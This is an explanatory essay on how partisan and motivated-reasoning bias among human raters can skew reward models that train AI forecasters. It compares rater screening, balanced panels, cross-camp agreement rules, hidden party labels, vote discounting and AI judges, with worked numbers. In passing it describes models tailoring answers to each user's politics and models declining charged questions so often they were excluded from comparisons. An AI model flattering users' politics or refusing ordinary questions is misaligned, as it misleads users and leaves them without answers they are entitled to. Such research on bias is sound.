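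Partisan bias doesn't appear on every charged subject. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* found no significant partisan differences in how 1,114 people interpreted data on masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* found bias. More numerate participants were better at telling two fictitious studies apart, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether numeracy changed the political direction of their errors.

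Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* that such results may be mixed because the effect of ability depends on the topic. They gave 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the UK a 16-question quiz about the news. One question asked British participants whether Muslims make up more than 20% of the UK's population. The answer is no, which someone opposed to immigration might be reluctant to accept.

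Participants got 40.5% of answers right when the truth conflicted with their position on an issue, and scored 18 points higher when it agreed. Each extra point on a 12-item reasoning test raised both scores by about one percentage point, so it did nothing overall to close the gap. The effects on individual topics varied much more:

| Topic | Change in the gap for each level of education (out of five) | Change in the gap for each point on the reasoning test |
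|---|---|---|
| Science and public health | +4.1 points | +0.7, not significant |
| Climate change | −0.9, not significant | +0.7, marginally significant |
| Immigration | −4.5 points | +0.4, not significant |
| Inequality | −0.3, not significant | −1.4 points |

Cefala and colleagues suggest that views on science are a larger part of educated people's identity than of other people's. In their data, people with higher ability also held stronger positions on science. A developer who required raters to have a university degree might therefore reduce bias in forecasts about migration but increase it in forecasts about a vaccine.

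Cefala and colleagues leave open how much of the 18-point gap comes from hope and how much from prior beliefs.

Careful reasoners are at least more consistent. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to mark GPT-4's answers to reasoning questions as right or wrong, then to mark them again. Participants who scored high on a reasoning test repeated 92% of their verdicts, against 45% for low scorers. The high scorers also disagreed with an expert less often (8% against 34%). Besides being small, the study had no political content, and a rater can be consistent without being fair, for example by always favoring her own party's forecast.

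Removing careless raters can strengthen a shared bias. Suppose half of a pool clicks at random and the other half picks the agreeable forecast 60% of the time, so that forecast wins 55% of the votes. If a reasoning test screens out everyone who clicks at random, the agreeable forecast's share rises to 60% and the reward gap roughly doubles, from 0.2 to 0.41. Screening also makes any real ability to recognise the better forecast more visible, so it is still worthwhile if the remaining raters have that ability and the developer deals with their politics separately.

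### Balancing political camps

Suppose 64% of a developer's raters support the Democrats, 27% support the Republicans and 9% are neutral. Supporters of each party pick the forecast that suits their side 60% of the time, and neutral raters split evenly. The pro-Democratic forecast then wins

0.64 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 0.4 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 53.7%

of comparisons. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, a model that originally gave each forecast half the time would end up giving the pro-Democratic one 82% of the time.

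Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would bring the vote back to 50%. The developer could get the same result from the existing pool by counting each Republican's vote about 2.4 times. The weighting makes the result noisier, as if the pool had 76 partisans instead of 91, but removing a fixed lean is worth that small loss of precision.

The two sides' biases cancel only if they are equally strong, which seems a reasonable starting assumption. A 2022 study by Guay and Johnston found "little evidence" that liberals and conservatives differ in this respect, as quoted by Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who re-examined the study. But one side may care more about a particular election. If Republicans chose the forecast favoring their side 65% of the time and Democrats chose theirs 60% of the time, the pro-Democratic forecast would win 47.5% of comparisons in a pool with equal numbers of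 each. After training, the model would give that forecast only 27% of the time.

If users rate their own answers, a politically balanced pool of raters also doesn't stop the model from tailoring answers to each user's politics, because only Republicans rate the replies to Republicans. If annotators do the rating, the developer can assign prompts without regard to politics, so that Democrats and Republicans are equally likely to rate a reply to a self-described Republican. This removes the reward for tailoring, unless the guidelines tell annotators to judge each reply as the user would.

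Recruiting equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would do nothing to offset a hope that both groups share. Nearly everyone wants a patient to recover, for example, and people far from a war may all want a ceasefire.

Balancing raters politically keeps partisan bias from obscuring their ability to recognise accurate forecasts, but doesn't improve that ability. Suppose a neutral rater picks the more accurate forecast 55% of the time, and partisans have the same ability in addition to their usual bias. The table shows how often the more accurate forecast wins.

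| Pool of raters | When it favours the Democrats | When it favours the Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 64% Democrats, 27% Republicans, 9% neutral | 58% | 51% |
| Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans | 55% | 55% |
| Equal numbers, but no ability to recognise accuracy | 50% | 50% |

### Requiring agreement across camps

A developer can reward answers that people on both sides approve of, instead of averaging votes. The best-known example is Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write corrections to posts and rate one another's corrections. A note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other, so a large majority on one side isn't enough.

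The system does not have to ask raters about their politics, because it can infer their viewpoints from how they rate. In simplified form, it models each rating as

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

If one camp likes a note and the other dislikes it, the last term accounts for the difference. The system publishes notes whose general appeal is high.

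Suppose R's supporters have a viewpoint of +1 and its opponents −1, and ignore the first two terms. One answer gets 0.8 from supporters and 0.4 from opponents, so its general appeal is 0.6 and its slant is 0.2. Another gets 0.65 from both, so its appeal is 0.65 and its slant is zero. If 90% of raters support R, a simple average ranks the slanted answer higher, by 0.76 to 0.65, while the Community Notes rule ranks the other one higher.

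A simpler version scores each answer by its approval in the camp that likes it less. In Stray and colleagues' results on divisive issues, answers written from one side would score 0.47 or 0.48 under this rule, and balanced answers would score 0.68.

For probabilities, however, such a rule rewards compromise. Suppose R's supporters expect 65%, its opponents expect 35%, and both like a forecast less the further it is from what they expect. The rule scores a forecast by the approval of whichever camp likes it less, so 50% scores highest whether the evidence supports 40% or 80%. The rule works better for the explanation. If both camps agree that an answer describes the polls fairly, neither is likely to have approved it only because it matched their hopes.

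### Hiding the user's side or the party's name

An annotator can't favour the user's party if she doesn't know what it is. The developer could remove statements such as "I am a Democrat" from the prompt before the annotator sees it. This removes one reason to reward tailored replies, but the reply may still reveal the user's politics, and the annotator still has her own preferences. Removing what users say about themselves also hides relevant expertise, such as when a user has said that she is a neuroscientist.

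The developer could limit the influence of raters' own preferences by hiding which party each forecast favours. Raters would see the parties labelled P and Q at random, along with evidence that uses the same labels, such as P's lead in the polls and how often similar leads have lasted. This prevents raters from favouring a forecast because they hope or already expect a particular party to win, but it also prevents them from using relevant knowledge about the parties.

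Well-informed raters may recognise the election even when the party names are hidden, so the developer should ask them afterwards which party is which. If 65% answer correctly, about 30% probably recognised the parties and the rest guessed. If those 30% choose the forecast that favours their own side 60% of the time and the others choose it half the time, raters will choose it in 53% of comparisons overall, rather than the 60% expected if they all recognised the parties. Hiding names works less well for a prognosis, because everyone knows to hope for survival.

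### Giving suspect votes less weight

A developer can also keep every rater and discount the votes that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by adding a number to the Bradley–Terry formula, written here as s:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(r_A − r_B)))

(Horter and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty weight.) When s is large, the formula treats a vote as a reliable guide to the rewards. When s is near zero, it treats the vote as close to a coin toss. Developers normally use one value for all votes, but Horter and colleagues calculate a separate value for each:

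s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that bias influenced the rater's choice, t is the value of D at which the discount reaches one half, and k sets how sharply the discount takes effect. If k is 10 and t is 0.5, s is 0.95 for a vote with a D of 0.2 and 0.05 for a vote with a D of 0.8.

When two answers have equal rewards, each vote pulls the rewards apart in proportion to its s. Three biased votes at 0.05 have a combined pull of 0.15, so one unbiased vote at 0.95 outweighs them. Lowering s for everyone would not help, because the formula would then fit the same votes with a larger reward gap. If 60% of raters prefer one forecast, for example, the fitted gap is 0.41/s.

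Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions about well-known errors of judgement, such as thinking a specific description is more probable than a general one that includes it. Each question had an unbiased answer and a biased one, and they simulated raters who often chose the biased answer. The table shows results for the larger set, which has about 29,000 questions. The untrained model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time.

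| Biased votes for each unbiased vote | Unbiased answers after ordinary training | Unbiased answers after training with discounted votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method works only as well as the model that detects bias. For the 21 types of error that this model identified more than 85% of the time, discounting raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 points compared with ordinary training. For the four types on which the model did little better than guessing, the gain was at most one point.

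None of these errors was partisan, and all the questions had known answers. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each type to correct the detector where its judgments were systematically reversed. But nobody can label the unbiased choice in an election forecast before the vote.

Developers could instead discount votes by a fixed rule based on each rater's party, but such a rule can easily discount too much. In the pool with 64% Democrats, ignoring every vote that suits the rater's own party leaves mainly Democrats who voted for the pro-Republican forecast, so the pro-Democratic forecast gets only 34% of the remaining votes. Counting each own-side vote as two-thirds of a vote would cancel the lean exactly, because two-thirds of the 60% who vote for their own side equals the 40% who vote the other way. But the developer would need to know the 60% figure, and the rule would still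 discount people who chose their own side's forecast for good reasons.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to override people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They say they do this only where long-running psychological research shows that people choose less rationally. This defense is convincing for errors of logic, but less convincing when the detector's output differs from a rater's judgment about an election.

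### AI models as judges

An AI judge belongs to no political party and has no personal need for a medical cure. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still respond to political cues as people do. They repeated four studies on ten models from five companies, without asking the models to play a character. In one of the original studies, people moved closer to their party's position on an energy law when they expected to have to justify their party affiliation.

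The models did not reproduce the human pattern. Across conditions, their average opinions generally tracked people's only weakly, and their ratings of argument strength matched people's poorly. Several models declined to answer so often that the researchers excluded them from some comparisons. A judge that abstains on charged questions would leave the developer without ratings where the developer worries most about human bias.

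These results don't show that AI judges are impartial. Pate and colleagues compared opinions between conditions, so a model that favoured one side equally in every condition would show no change. Most of the models were also small or old.

A model can reproduce people's partisan bias when asked to answer as they would. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used ratings from 522 people who judged the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. People rated headlines that leaned towards their own side about 0.5 points higher than headlines that leaned the other way. When GPT-5.2 was given descriptions of the same people and answered for them, its gap was 86% as large. The gap was 36% as large for a smaller Gemma model and close to zero for a small Llama model. Asking a capable AI judge to rate a forecast as a particular user would is therefore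 likely to reintroduce that user's bias.

A developer also cannot safely replace a balanced human panel with simulated partisans. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had a language model replace emotive words in headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. The new wording made no difference to 179 Republicans, but conservatives simulated by six models responded to it strongly. A second experiment also changed the headlines' framing, which did make human conservatives trust them more. All six models predicted that people who identified most strongly with their political side would respond most, but the human participants showed no such pattern.

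A judge trained on human ratings can inherit their bias. This is clearest for a reward model, which is trained to predict those ratings, but general-purpose chatbots used as judges have usually had similar training. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) found human-like decision-making errors in models that had learned from instructions and human feedback. This makes it plausible that a judge of forecasts would inherit its raters' bias, although the errors studied were not political. As with a chatbot's own forecasts, a developer could test for this by comparing the judge before and after its training on human ratings.

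Using a single judge can also turn a slight lean into a complete one. In the pool with more Democrats, the pro-Democratic forecast's share stayed at 54% because the human raters disagreed. A judge that is 54% confident in that forecast and always reports its favourite would choose it every time. The developer should record the judge's confidence instead of its choice, and use several judges with different training, since judges trained on the same ratings would probably make the same mistakes.

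### Accurate panels and ordinary values

The main argument against selecting raters is that accurate forecasters may not share other people's values. The Good Judgment volunteers knew more about politics than the general population and scored higher on intelligence tests. Alsagheer and colleagues recommend screening raters, but also warn that a narrow pool can fit a model to the outlook of a few people.

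Even an answer about probability involves value judgments, and superforecasters have no special authority on those. One is whether to tell a patient who asks about treatment her chance of surviving five years, since she may not want to hear it unless she asks for it. Another is whether a ceasefire that leaves an army in place should be called peace, which citizens may disagree about.

Selecting raters for traits associated with less bias can exclude people who are sometimes right. In the European quiz, participants who trusted institutions more showed less motivated reasoning, so a developer might prefer them as raters. But Cefala and colleagues note that early in the pandemic, officials discouraged people from buying masks and called them ineffective, mainly because hospitals were short of them. A panel chosen for its trust in institutions might have marked down a correct forecast that this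 advice would change.

This objection applies much less to selecting the people who estimate probabilities. A developer can have a small panel with proven forecasting records estimate the probability, and a broad panel compare explanations that all state that probability. The two sets of ratings should train separate reward models. A single model trained on both could reward the forecasters' taste in explanations along with their accuracy, or reward probabilities shaped by what the public hopes will happen.
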